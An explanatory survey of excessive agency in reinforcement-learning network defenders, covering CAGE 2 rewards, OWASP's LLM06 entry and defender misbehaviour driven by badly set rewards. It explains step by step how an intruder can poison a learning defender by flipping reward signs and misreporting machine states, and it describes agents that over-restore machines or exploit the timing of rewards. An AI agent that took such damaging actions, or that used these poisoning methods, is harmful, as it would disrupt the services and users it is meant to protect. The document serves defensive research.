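# Excessive Agency in Reinforcement-Learning Defenders and the Risks of Giving Autonomous Systems Authority to Act

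## Learned defenders, their powers, and the meaning of excessive agency

A learned defender is a program that chooses and carries out protective actions on a computer network or a physical plant. It has learned from data or experience which actions to choose, instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. It might cut an infected laptop off from the network, rebuild a server from a clean copy, or close a valve. Much of the research on such programs uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

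The main argument for learned defenders is speed. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) describes intruders who get from first reconnaissance to stolen data within minutes, faster than human analysts can respond. *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) notes that human defenders sometimes cannot reach a system because the communication link is unreliable or the attacker has interfered with it.

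But a program that can disconnect a machine within seconds can disconnect the wrong one just as quickly, and an intruder who understands the program may be able to cause that mistake on purpose. Security practitioners say software has excessive agency when it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, so that a wrong or manipulated decision does damage. They coined the term for a different kind of software, and it needs some adjustment to fit learned defenders.

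### From raising an alarm to acting on it

Much of the machine learning in network security is used in detectors, which classify activity as harmless or suspicious and raise an alarm if it is suspicious. In *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) note the drawback that a detector provides no countermeasure against the attacker it has found. A person still has to decide what to do, and a false alarm wastes some of their time. A learned defender makes that decision itself. If it acts on a false alarm, whoever was using the machine suffers the consequences before any analyst has looked at the alarm.

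*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates et al., 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, describes how RL treats this job. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers that summarises the network (for example, one bit per machine to mark whether a sensor has detected a compromise). It then picks one action from its action set, which is everything it is technically able to do. The network changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward.

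Formally this is a Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the network can be in and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R is the set of possible rewards, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, with no memory of anything earlier. The agent looks for the policy π(a | s) that gives the highest expected value of

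G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

That one sum has to include everything the designers care about. Hicks and colleagues give example rewards of −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring a machine, and +0.1 for leaving things alone. Suppose these apply at each time step without discounting, a restore always works, and the intruder does not come back. If p is the chance that a given machine is compromised, then over one step restoring earns −1 and waiting earns 0.1 − 2p on average, so restoring is better once p passes 55%. Over ten steps, with an intruder who would otherwise stay for all ten, waiting earns 1 − 20p on average, while restoring at once and then waiting earns −0.1, so the threshold drops to 5.5%. With these rewards, a defender that is working correctly and following the best policy will rebuild machines that are very probably clean. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much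 a rebuild disrupts the people who use the machine, and the −1 is only someone's estimate of that.

In practice the agent has to work out p itself, because the true state of a network is too large to give it. The disk of one workstation alone may hold a terabyte. The formal model for acting on incomplete information is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a set of possible observations Ω and a function O(o | s, a) that gives the probability of each observation. For a network defender, the observations are alerts, and it has to act on what they suggest about the state.

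Du and Kiekintveld show how little a defender can see. They built a test network of eight machines: two public web servers, a time server, a database, an internal web server and three workstations. Every five seconds their defender receives, for each machine, the number of new alerts, whether the machine is up, whether a honeypot (a fake service meant to attract intruders) is active on it, whether any trap has fired, and the times of exploit attempts and contacts with decoys. It does not receive the most important fact, whether an intruder controls the machine. In the episode they trace, an intruder breaks into a web server and sets off a single alert that looks like any other malformed request that morning. Later, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan indistinguishable from an attacker's. Isolating the web server early would have stopped the attack but disconnected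 its users, while doing nothing left the database open.

### CybORG and the CAGE 2 network

An RL agent learns by making mistakes, and few owners would allow that on a live network, so researchers train defenders in simulators. One of the most widely used is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, which Standen and colleagues built at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. CybORG can run the same scenario in simulation or emulation. Simulation is fast enough for training. It treats each action as a rule with preconditions and effects, and applies that rule to a stored description of the network. Emulation runs the action as a real command on virtual machines in a commercial cloud, which lets researchers check whether a trained defender also works on real software.

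CybORG is the basis of the CAGE challenges, public competitions run by TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* page dates the second, CAGE 2, to April to July 2022. Entrants had to supply a defender for a small factory's network, which has three subnets, or separate segments. The first holds non-critical user machines. The second holds the servers that support them and the machine from which the defender works. The third holds three operational hosts and the operational server, which must keep running for the network to function.

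The attacker starts each episode with full control of one user machine, from which the defender can never evict it. It then discovers other machines, identifies the services they run, exploits one of those services, gains root access (full administrative control) and, if it reaches the operational server, degrades it. The organisers wrote three opponents as fixed scripts. B-line has the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander works through each subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender can recognise a network that is not under attack.

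Against them the defender has these actions, one per time step:

| Action | What it does | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Sweeps the whole network for signs of activity | Gives only a broad view |
| Analyse | Examines one machine in depth | Covers one machine at a time |
| Deploy decoy | Sets up one of eight fake services to slow the attacker | Some decoys have no effect on some machines |
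| Remove | Ejects an attacker from one machine | Fails once the attacker has root access |
| Restore | Returns one machine to a clean state, even if the attacker has root access | Disrupts work on that machine |

The defender can also do nothing. Kiely and colleagues give the size of the action set as 145. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts nine user machines and four servers in the CAGE network. Eleven actions (analyse, eight decoys, remove and restore) can each target any of these thirteen machines, which makes 143. Monitoring and doing nothing, which need no target, bring the total to 145. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) counts only seven decoys, which would not give a total of 145.

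Restore is the only action that works against an attacker with root access. It is also the one that interrupts legitimate work, so each use lowers the defender's score.

CAGE 2 is easier for the defender than a real network would be. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, point out that its default observation always shows the defender what the attacker has just done. They tried detection rates they considered more realistic, such as 50% for a new user account and 5% for a new session, and found that the rates affected performance. They warn that an agent trained on the wrong rates may fail in a real environment. *CybORG++* (2024) also reports a variety of bugs in the CAGE 2 version of the code, including several defender actions that did not work properly. A good CAGE 2 score is therefore better evidence of how well an agent performs in CAGE 2 than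 of how well it would perform elsewhere.

### What "excessive agency" means

The term "excessive agency" comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* concerns applications built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. It defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output cause damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The model may have made something up, or an attacker may have inserted instructions into a document it read. In both cases, the damage depends on what the surrounding system lets the model do.

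OWASP traces excessive agency to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy, often in combination. Its example of excessive functionality is an application that needs to read documents but uses a tool that can also modify and delete them. A comparable defender would be an agent whose job is to watch the network and place decoys, but whose action set also includes Restore.

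A tool has excessive permissions when the account behind it can do more than the task requires. OWASP describes a tool for reading data that logs into a database with an identity that can also change and delete records. A defender has the same problem if its owner wants it to isolate workstations but gives it an administrator account that can also isolate the operational server. Excessive autonomy means that nothing independent of the model checks a high-impact action before it happens, as when an application deletes a user's files without the user's confirmation. A defender has excessive autonomy if it can rebuild the main database server without such a check.

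The "06" in the entry's title is its rank in the 2025 list. The 2026 edition ranks it third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. In a supporter's endorsement included in OWASP's press release (2026), Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, also calls excessive agency "now number three". He adds that the experts' ranking and the record of real incidents agree most clearly on this risk.

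OWASP wrote the entry for language-model applications, so applying it to RL defenders extends it. Most of it still applies, because the definition does not depend on why the model went wrong. The cause can be a badly weighted reward or a falsified sensor instead of a malicious prompt. RL defenders are the easier case in one respect. A language model with an open-ended tool can produce commands that nobody foresaw, whereas the CAGE 2 defender picks from a numbered list of 145 options that anyone can read.

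Learned defenders are harder to restrict in another respect. OWASP mostly recommends permission scoping, which limits a system to what its task requires and enforces the limit outside the system. This works well for a system that summarises email, because it doesn't need the dangerous function of sending it. But a defender needs dangerous functions to do its task. Without Restore, the CAGE 2 agent cannot evict an attacker with root access. So a defender's excessive agency usually lies in details such as which machines it may restore, how many at once, and whether someone must approve first.

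Human oversight commonly takes one of two forms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens, and OWASP recommends this for high-impact actions. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. The choice matters a good deal in Du and Kiekintveld's test network, where an episode lasts about eight minutes and the defender makes a decision every five seconds, so it could make sixty decisions in the time a five-minute approval takes.

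### How an attacker can influence a defender

Excessive agency does not require an attacker, but an attacker has several ways to exploit it.

The most direct attack is to falsify the defender's observations by forging alerts or suppressing real ones. An intruder can also tamper with rewards if the defender keeps learning after deployment. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) considers both kinds of attack against a defender that continually retrains. Each experience the agent learns from consists of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. In one attack, the intruder flips the sign of some rewards, for instance in 5% of all experiences, so that good choices look bad. In the other, the intruder corrupts the reported state of certain machines, which may cause the agent to miss the action it should take next.

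Poisoning means altering the data or rewards from which an agent learns. An attacker who can reach the stored training data can do this without interfering with the live system. Poisoning can make the agent perform worse in general, or it can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

The action command is also open to attack because it has to travel from the defender to the machine that carries it out. In Du and Kiekintveld's network, for example, a reboot command is sent over a remote login. Someone who controlled that path could in principle change the command's target or drop it, so even a correct choice by the policy would not have its intended effect.

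Lastly, the attacker can work through the environment without tampering with the defender. Hicks and colleagues stress that in RL the environment is everything other than the agent, including the adversary. An intruder who runs a noisy scan from a machine that the business depends on gives the defender accurate information and perhaps a reason to isolate that machine. Adding data to the observation is not a simple fix, since Hicks and colleagues caution that irrelevant features may enlarge the attack surface.

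An induced action is a harmful action that the defender takes because an attacker has shaped its inputs or training, such as isolating a healthy server. In induced inaction, the attacker gets the defender to stand by while an intrusion spreads. Both errors can also happen without manipulation. Du and Kiekintveld note that a naive defender may mistake an administrator's scans for an intruder's and isolate the wrong machine, or mistake the intruder for a noisy administrator and wait too long. An attacker only has to make one of these errors more likely. The distinction matters for prevention because tighter permissions limit the damage from an induced action but do nothing about induced inaction.

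Published tests often leave out attempts to manipulate the defender. Du and Kiekintveld explicitly exclude poisoning and other attacks on the defender's machine learning, and their attackers follow fixed scripts. These limits are reasonable for a study, but a buyer cannot use the results to predict how the defender would behave against someone who had studied it.

### How far deployment has got

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) reported that most deployed network defences still ran on rules and needed a lot of human involvement. Five years later, Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States wrote that autonomous cyber agents were "still not used in practice". One reason they gave was that training takes thousands and sometimes millions of rounds, each starting from a fresh network,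 and a real company's network can't be reset that often. Another was that the agents' neural networks usually expect a fixed number of inputs and actions, so a change in the size of the defended network or a new defensive tool can mean retraining from scratch. By then, trials had gone beyond simulation. British defence researchers had run a trained agent against a live attack on a physical test rig, where its mistakes could not lock out real customers.

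The publications of 2025 and 2026 do not report a change. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) builds on British defence research and says that the goal of that research is fully autonomous defence. The research trains its agents in simulators. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), funded by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the UK's defence laboratory, also uses abstract simulations and treats better evaluation as a prerequisite for deployment. Hicks and colleagues call a simulator the standard way to train a network defence agent.

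Du and Kiekintveld's setup is more realistic, since their agent trains directly on running machines with real software and emulated users. After three days of training on a single graphics processor, it had roughly half the losses of two standard RL methods. They use "operational networks" in their title to mean an emulated company network, not a production network with real attackers and users.

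The gap between simulator and reality partly explains the slow progress. Standen and colleagues trained 21 agents in the CybORG simulator and ran each ten times in the emulator. The agents succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs, or 66%, a figure researchers often cite for this gap. Nearly half the agents succeeded every time. Four never did, at least one of them probably because it had come to rely on a quirk of the simulator. But these were attacking agents on a network of three machines, so although the result shows that a policy can fail when it leaves the simulator, it does not show how often a defender would.

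The public evidence on RL defenders comes from simulators, emulated networks and test rigs. Some RL defenders may still be running in live networks, since a company or armed force that used one might well not disclose it. Evidence of harm to real users has to come from automatic blocking tools, which organisations already run and which act on detections without a policy learned by RL.

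## A simulated network defender that disrupts the service it protects

A defender can do harm if the rewards its designers chose teach it that interrupting a service carries little penalty, even when nobody has forged its alerts, poisoned its training or interfered with its commands. The CAGE 2 contest is a good example because its organisers published the formula that scores a defender, and later researchers examined how agents trained on that formula behave.

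### The price of a restore

At every time step, according to Kiely and colleagues, the CAGE 2 defender receives the reward

R = −0.1(H − 1) − S − B − 10I

The attacker has root access on H ordinary machines and S servers. B is 1 if the defender has just restored a machine, and I is 1 if the attacker has just degraded the operational server, which the organisers call an impact. Each is otherwise 0. The formula subtracts 1 from H because the attacker keeps a permanent foothold on one user machine. The best possible total is zero, which requires that the attacker gains root access nowhere else and the defender never restores a machine.

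One impact carries the same penalty as ten restores, a server under the attacker's control for ten steps, or a user machine under its control for a hundred. The total score doesn't show which of these happened. Over 100 steps against B-line, the attacker that takes the shortest route to the operational server, the best contest entry lost between 11 and 12 points on average. Eleven restores of healthy machines would produce roughly that score, and so would one impact and one restore. Kiely and colleagues found that the three leading entries scored about equally well with very different strategies. One mostly analysed machines and removed intruders early, while the other two relied on decoys.

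The penalty for a restore is also the same for every machine, 1 point, whether the defender restores the operational server or an office workstation. The defender loses 10 points if the attacker degrades the operational server, but only 1 if it takes that server down itself as a precaution. Some difference makes sense, since an attacker's outage may well last longer or do lasting damage, but the formula doesn't tie the factor of ten to how much downtime would harm a particular owner.

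In a one-step example, let p again be the chance that an intruder controls a given machine, and suppose the intruder would cause exactly one impact in the next step unless the defender restores the machine now. Waiting then carries an average penalty of 10p and restoring carries a penalty of 1, so restoring is better whenever p is above 10%. At that threshold, nine in ten restores are, on average, of machines with no intruder.

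Now suppose that an outage really does 5 points of harm to the owner, perhaps because the machine runs a production line. Restoring is then worthwhile only when 10p > 5, so the threshold should be 50%. But the agent still acts on the 1-point penalty it was trained with. Given a hundred alarms at p = 20%, it restores a hundred times and prevents twenty impacts. The simulator counts this as 100 points of harm to prevent 200. For the owner, the outages do 500 points of harm to prevent the same 200, so ignoring all the alarms would have been better.

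In general, the threshold is the penalty for a restore divided by the penalty for an impact. A designer who raises the impact penalty to stress how important the service is therefore makes the defender interrupt the service even more readily. For example, raising the impact penalty from 10 to 20 halves the threshold to 5%.

The example is simplified. If an intruder stays for ten steps and causes an impact in each, the threshold drops to 1% with the simulator's restore penalty or 5% with the owner's. But the attacker can return from its permanent foothold, so a restore may keep it out for only a few steps. If the machine is a server, restoring it also avoids the 1-point penalty for an attacker with root access, which lowers the original threshold to about 9%. The defender can also analyse a machine or remove an intruder who has not yet gained root access. Neither action carries a penalty,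 but either uses up the only action for that step. And p is an estimate from incomplete alerts. These factors move the threshold up or down, but it still depends on the penalty someone chose for a restore.

Yawning Titan, another simulator for training defenders, uses different rewards. The defender loses 1 point for restoring a machine, 8 for adding a deceptive machine and 10 for isolating a machine, and it gains 0.5 for doing nothing. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), who describe these values in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, call them arbitrary and found no clear justification for them.

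### What agents learn from these prices

Bates and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute also tested what happens without most of the penalties. They used MiniCAGE, a faster reimplementation of CAGE 2, and trained agents against B-line with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the RL algorithm contest entrants used most often. Some agents learned from the default CAGE 2 reward and others from a "sparse positive" reward, which has no penalty for restores. It gives 1 for each step in which the attacker is still in the user subnet and has compromised nothing beyond its foothold, and 0 otherwise. The team trained each version 25 times and tested the resulting policies over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

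| Average per episode | Default reward | Sparse positive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Impacts on the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Privileged access to the operational server | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Privileged access to enterprise machines | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Privileged access to user machines | 4.20 | 20.64 |

The agents with the default reward almost always prevented the most heavily penalized event, an impact. But they let the attacker gain privileged access to the operational server about eight times per episode, and to enterprise machines about 22 times. The other agents mostly confined the attacker to user machines, where it could do the least damage. They also restored machines less often, and mainly restored user machines, although their reward did not penalize restoring.

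The timing of the reward may explain part of the difference. In each step of CAGE 2, the attacker moves first, the defender moves second, and the simulator then calculates the reward. If the attacker takes over a server and the defender restores it within the same step, the defender loses 1 point for the restore and none for the intrusion. To catch such cases, Bates and colleagues count the compromised machines both during the step and at its end, and take the larger number. On this measure, the agents with the sparse reward averaged 1.29 compromised machines per step, and those with the default reward averaged 1.41.

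That is a small advantage, and the agents with the sparse reward allowed about nine times as many impacts as the default agents. They also had more compromised machines per step in their worst 5% of episodes, 3.11 against 2.02. An owner for whom a single impact is a disaster might reasonably prefer the default agents despite their restores.

A reward without penalties doesn't reliably produce a defender that restores sparingly either. Bates and colleagues ran the same comparison in Yawning Titan, on a chain of up to 50 machines with an attacker whose attacks never fail. The defender could scan, restore or place a decoy. When the attacker moved first, agents trained with the sparse positive reward restored a machine in all 100 steps of the average episode. On the 50-machine network this was provably the best they could do, and all 25 training runs found it. The agents presumably kept restoring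 the machine where the attacker enters, so nobody could have worked on it. When the defender moved first, agents trained with the same reward placed decoys in 99 steps out of 100 and hardly restored at all. When the attacker moved first, a more complicated reward that included a penalty of 0.5 per restore only reduced the number of restores to 81. So whether a learned defender keeps interrupting a machine can depend on an artificial detail of the simulator, such as who moves first.

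Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, also adjust the reward, but they use advice from a language model. During training, they periodically send Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a summary of recent steps in which an intrusion spread to a new machine. The model recommends an action for each machine (analyse, remove or restore), and if the PPO agent has chosen an action that fits the advice, its reward for that step rises by at most 0.01. The researchers discard the language model after training, so it never has authority over a network. On CAGE 2, their agents finished with an average score of −17.9 against B-line, compared with −21.5 for ordinary PPO. Against Meander, the attacker that works through one subnet at a time, they averaged −28.6, compared with −30.4 for ordinary PPO.

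The scheme is biased towards restoring. If the language model's latest answer doesn't mention a newly compromised machine, restoring that machine earns the full bonus. The direct effect is tiny, since a bonus of 0.01 would lower the threshold in the one-step example from 10% to 9.9%. But Martinez and colleagues report only total rewards, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from fewer intrusions, fewer restores or both.

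### A measure of resilience that leaves out the defender's own outages

Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, wanted a measure closer to what an organisation cares about. They define resilience as the ability to recover from an attack with minimal effect on people's work. Their example is a payroll system, in which employees log in through an authentication server, submit their hours on a web server and fetch payslips from a database. Over any period, the loss of resilience is

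D = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ Nⱼ × cost(i, j)

The index i runs over three goals: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody alters the data without permission) and availability (users can reach the service). The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and measure how much the owner cares about each goal. The index j runs over the three servers, Nⱼ is the number of steps in which the attacker disrupted server j, and cost(i, j) is how much each disruption of server j harms goal i. An online shop could give availability a weight of 0.8, and a hospital could double the costs for the authentication server.

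They compared five defenders against B-line on an extended version of CAGE 2 and averaged the number of successful impacts over 100 episodes.

| Defender | How it works | Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Watches without acting | 964 |
| Restore | Follows a fixed rule and restores machines that look suspicious | 837 |
| PPO | Learned by ordinary RL | 99 |
| Blue-R | PPO, but must choose Remove or Restore once it has found a compromised machine | 29 |
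| Blue-RD | Blue-R, plus decoys on as many machines as possible while the network looks clean | 2 |

Against the attacker, these differences are large, and the ranking stayed the same across five network layouts with 100 attacks on each. The fixed rule's result also shows the risk of relying on restoring machines. The rule kept restoring them, but the attacker eventually took over one of the critical services and kept it, so users experienced both the interruptions and most of the attack's effects.

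Nⱼ counts only the attacker's successes, so it misses disruption caused by the defender. If Blue-R restores the database on payday because of a false alarm, employees cannot get their payslips, but Nⱼ stays at zero and the measured availability remains perfect. The training reward included a penalty of 1 for that restore, but the resilience measure includes none. This omission matters most for the two defenders that did best, because their design forces them to respond to any suspected compromise with Remove or Restore. A defender with a result of 2 impacts could have made a handful of restores or hundreds.

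The formula could easily include this harm if, for the availability goal, Nⱼ counted every step in which server j was out of service, whoever caused it. Blue-RD might still come first, since decoys don't interrupt anyone's service, but we can't tell from the published counts. The averages also hide some variation between attacks. When Cadet and colleagues grouped 100 attacks on the PPO defender by how they unfolded, 16% fell into a group in which the loss of resilience peaked at about twice the overall average.

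### Changing a defender's priorities while it runs

If the trained priorities turn out to be wrong, the owner could retrain the defender, but retraining takes time and priorities can shift during an incident. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues at the American software company Kitware tried to correct a trained defender without retraining it.

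Their version of CAGE 2 includes an authentication server, a database and a web server, which they deliberately left out of the reward so that a defender could score well without protecting them. PPO agents trained on this reward ignored the three servers. Against an attacker that targets those servers, the agents scored −588, far better than the −3,199 of a defender that only monitors, but both defenders lost the same amount of resilience.

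At each step, the method mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(a | o) = (1 − α) π_RL(a | o) + α π_align(a | o)

The first part, π_RL, is the trained policy's probability of choosing action a after observation o. The second, π_align, comes from an alignment policy that needs no training. The alignment policy scores each action by how much it would help the chosen goal in one step, measures the distance d between that score and the ideal one, and gives the action a probability proportional to e^(−d). The trained policy alone determines the choice at α = 0, and the alignment policy alone determines it at α = 1. An adaptive version sets α to 1 whenever the defender observes that the attacker has hit one of the three servers, and to 0 otherwise.

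For comparison, Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents with reward shaping, which adds a bonus, weighted by λ, during training for actions that help the goal. Each goal needs its own training run. The table shows results on the smallest network, with 16 machines and games of 200 steps. Each cell gives the CAGE 2 reward, followed by the loss of resilience (lower is better).

| Defender | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
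|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | −3,199 / 0.61 | −3,199 / 0.61 | −3,199 / 0.61 |
| PPO | −588 / 0.61 | −588 / 0.61 | −588 / 0.61 |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | −991 / 0.29 | −978 / 0.53 | −1,947 / 0.15 |
| Alignment policy only (α = 1) | −3,648 / 0.27 | −3,576 / 0.51 | −5,492 / 0.09 |
| Adaptive mix | −970 / 0.28 | −903 / 0.54 | −1,842 / 0.08 |
| Reward shaping (λ = 3) | −723 / 0.27 | −653 / 0.55 | −1,146 / 0.01 |

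Confidentiality depends on the authentication server and the database, integrity on the authentication server and the web server, and availability on all three. Protecting availability therefore increases resilience the most and reduces reward the most. On this network, reward shaping offers the best trade-off because it protects the servers about as well as the other methods, or better, while losing less reward.

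Reward shaping stops working on larger networks. Mujtaba and colleagues measured the share of steps in which an agent chose an action that served its goal. That share fell sharply for agents with reward shaping, and they suspect that the bonus is diluted as the number of states and actions grows. The adaptive agents stayed at about 0.52 on every network. However, the adaptive method reduced availability more as the networks grew, until availability was worse than with no active defender.

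| Machines | Possible actions | Share of helpful steps with reward shaping (confidentiality / integrity / availability) | Reward, adaptive mix for availability | Reward, monitoring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 178 | 0.90 / 0.94 / 0.89 | −1,842 | −3,199 |
| 31 | 343 | 0.72 / 0.89 / 0.87 | −5,353 | −5,483 |
| 46 | 508 | 0.55 / 0.74 / 0.06 | −11,206 | −8,343 |
| 61 | 673 | 0.06 / 0.21 / 0.00 | −17,074 | −9,248 |

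Restores explain only a little of this. On the smallest network, the alignment policy for availability lost about 2,300 points more than the monitor, but a game of 200 steps allows at most 200 restores at 1 point each. The attacker must have caused the rest, probably by moving on to machines that the reward does count once the defender had driven it off the three servers. The adaptive method did much better against an attacker that left those servers alone. On the smallest network, it then scored almost the same as the unmodified PPO agent, since there was little reason to switch.

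The paper's idea of availability has the same gap as the resilience measure it builds on. Under both, restoring a compromised server counts as helpful, even though it interrupts the service for a step. Mujtaba and colleagues do point out that a defender could sometimes keep the server online by removing the malicious process instead.

Mixing policies makes some actions less likely without ruling any of them out. The alignment policy gives every action some probability, since e^(−d) is positive for every finite distance, and when α is below 1 the trained policy adds its own share. If the trained policy would restore the operational server with a probability of 90%, an equal mix still does so at least 45% of the time. An action with a probability of only 0.1% per step has an 18% chance of happening at least once in a 200-step game. The adaptive version doesn't restrain the trained policy until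 the attacker has hit a critical server, and it reacts one step late because the damage only appears in the next observation. Since the observations determine which policy is in control, an intruder who could forge the right alert could presumably trigger the switch.

A hard limit would set the probability to zero. Blue-R's action mask, a list of forbidden actions that changes with the situation, is a similar limit, but it forbids everything except removing and restoring. To protect the operational server from its own defender, an owner would need to ban restoring that server without approval. The ban would hold whatever probabilities the policy produces if it were enforced by the permissions of the defender's account or by a shield that checks each proposed action.

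### Errors in the simulator

What a defender learns depends on more than the penalty for a restore. It also depends on how often intrusions occur in the simulator, whether the defender sees them and whether they are penalized. The original CAGE 2 code has faults in all three. *CybORG++* reports that some exploits fail on machines they should work on, that the defender's observations miss some intrusions, and that only certain types of exploit reliably trigger the penalty for a compromised machine. In the one-step example, these faults distort both p and the penalty for waiting. An agent trained on this code may learn to treat certain intrusions as harmless because the simulator fails to penalize them.

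The code also treats one type of decoy as another, and a defender that places a decoy imitating a file-transfer program called Femitter cannot remove it. This may have affected the contest, because the entry with the best score against B-line over 100 steps made heavy use of Femitter decoys, according to Kiely and colleagues. A strategy built on a faulty decoy needs retesting in corrected code before anyone relies on it, though the entry's score doesn't prove that the fault helped.

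In the defenders' favour, almost all contest entries scored exactly zero against Sleep, the opponent that does nothing, so they never restored a machine when there was no attack. But Oesch and colleagues noted that the default observation always shows the attacker's latest move, which makes a quiet network easy to recognise. Du and Kiekintveld built a test network where an administrator's health check looks just like an attacker's scan, which would be a harder test of whether a defender leaves healthy machines alone.

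*CybORG++* also supplies a corrected version of the original code, along with MiniCAGE. To check that MiniCAGE behaves like CAGE 2, its developers ran three simple defenders against two attackers in both simulators, for 500 episodes each, and found an almost perfect correlation between the total rewards. This is good evidence that the simulators agree for those six pairings, but weaker evidence that they agree for a trained agent, which may reach situations that none of the simple defenders did.

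A fixed order of moves is a further source of error, because real attackers and defenders don't take turns. When Bates and colleagues randomised the order in Yawning Titan, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, every type of agent did worse. Agents with a complicated reward of the usual kind had 5.65 compromised machines per step when the attacker moved first and 13.24 when the order was random. These agents had trained under the random order, so unfamiliarity was not the cause. Bates and colleagues recommend random order as the default for future tests, together with their count of compromises within each step. That count requires knowing which machines the attacker really controls, which is possible in a simulator but not in a live network.

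## A defender that isolates machines, trained on falsified data

The CAGE 2 defenders learned from data that no one had falsified, and their faults came mostly from the rewards and the simulator. A defender that keeps learning after installation has another weakness, because an intruder may be able to alter its training data. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018), by Yi Han and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, is an early test of this weakness.

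In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller decides how the switches forward traffic. A defender that works through the controller sees the whole network and can cut off any machine by changing forwarding rules. Han and colleagues emulated such a network with 32 machines and 48 links. One machine was the critical server, two others could take over its work, and the attacker controlled three from the start.

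At each step, the defender received 80 bits, one for each machine (compromised or not) and one for each link (on or off). It then chose one of 68 actions. It could isolate and patch any of the 32 machines, reconnect any of them, migrate the critical server (three options) or do nothing. Its reward depended on whether the critical server was safe, how many machines could still reach that server and how many the intruder had compromised. The reward also included penalties for migrating the server and for choosing an impossible action, such as isolating a machine that was already isolated.

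Han and colleagues made several simplifying assumptions. Both sides knew the full network map, and the attacker followed a fixed rule and had to take every machine along its path. The detector caught 90% of compromises and never raised a false alarm. With such a detector, every alarm is real unless someone forges it, so the defender has no incentive to learn caution and gives a single forged alarm as much weight as a real one. Other researchers have also neglected false alarms. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the network had no users apart from the attacker and the write-up did not mention false alarms.

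Han and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, a double deep Q-network (DDQN) and A3C. The DDQN agent estimates Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and picks the action with the highest estimate. The A3C agent learns the probability π(a | s) of choosing each action. Without interference, both agents learned to isolate four machines. The DDQN agent preserved 21 of the 32 machines, meaning those 21 were free of the intruder and could reach the critical server. The A3C agent preserved 20.

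### Flipping the sign of rewards

The DDQN agent learns from stored experiences, written (s, a, s′, r) for state, action, next state and reward. Training tries to reduce the squared error

L = (r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

in which a′ is the action the agent currently rates highest in s′. In the first attack, the intruder looks through each batch of experiences and calculates how steeply L changes with r. Among the experiences where flipping the reward's sign would increase the error, the intruder picks the one with the steepest slope and flips it.

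Suppose the reward r is 0.6, the discounted value of the next state is 0.2 and the agent's current estimate is 1.0. The reward plus the discounted value, minus the estimate, is −0.2, and the squared error is 0.04. With the reward flipped to −0.6, the difference is −1.4 and the squared error is 1.96. The agent then lowers its estimate of a good action far more than it should.

Han and colleagues let the intruder flip up to 5% of all rewards. The error rose as intended, but the agent still learned the best actions, though sometimes much later than without the attack. They don't explain why, but a simple average suggests a reason. If 5% of the rewards for every action had the wrong sign, an action with a true average reward of r would seem to earn 0.95r − 0.05r = 0.9r. Every action's value would shrink by a tenth, so their order would not change. The real attack isn't random, and an intruder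 who flipped more than half the rewards for one action could make that action look bad. But the attack picks whichever experience has the largest error, so the damage probably spreads over many actions.

The idea still appears in other fields. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on controlling wireless transmission, considers an attacker who flips or shrinks the reward whenever the agent is doing well.

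### Misreporting two machines

In the second attack, the intruder changes two bits of the next state s′, so that one compromised machine looks clean and one clean machine looks compromised. Against the DDQN agent, the intruder chooses the two machines as follows:

1. Find a′, the action the agent currently rates highest in s′.
2. Mark one compromised machine as clean, note how highly the agent now rates a′, and undo the change. Repeat this for every compromised machine.
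3. Do the same for every clean machine, marking each in turn as compromised.
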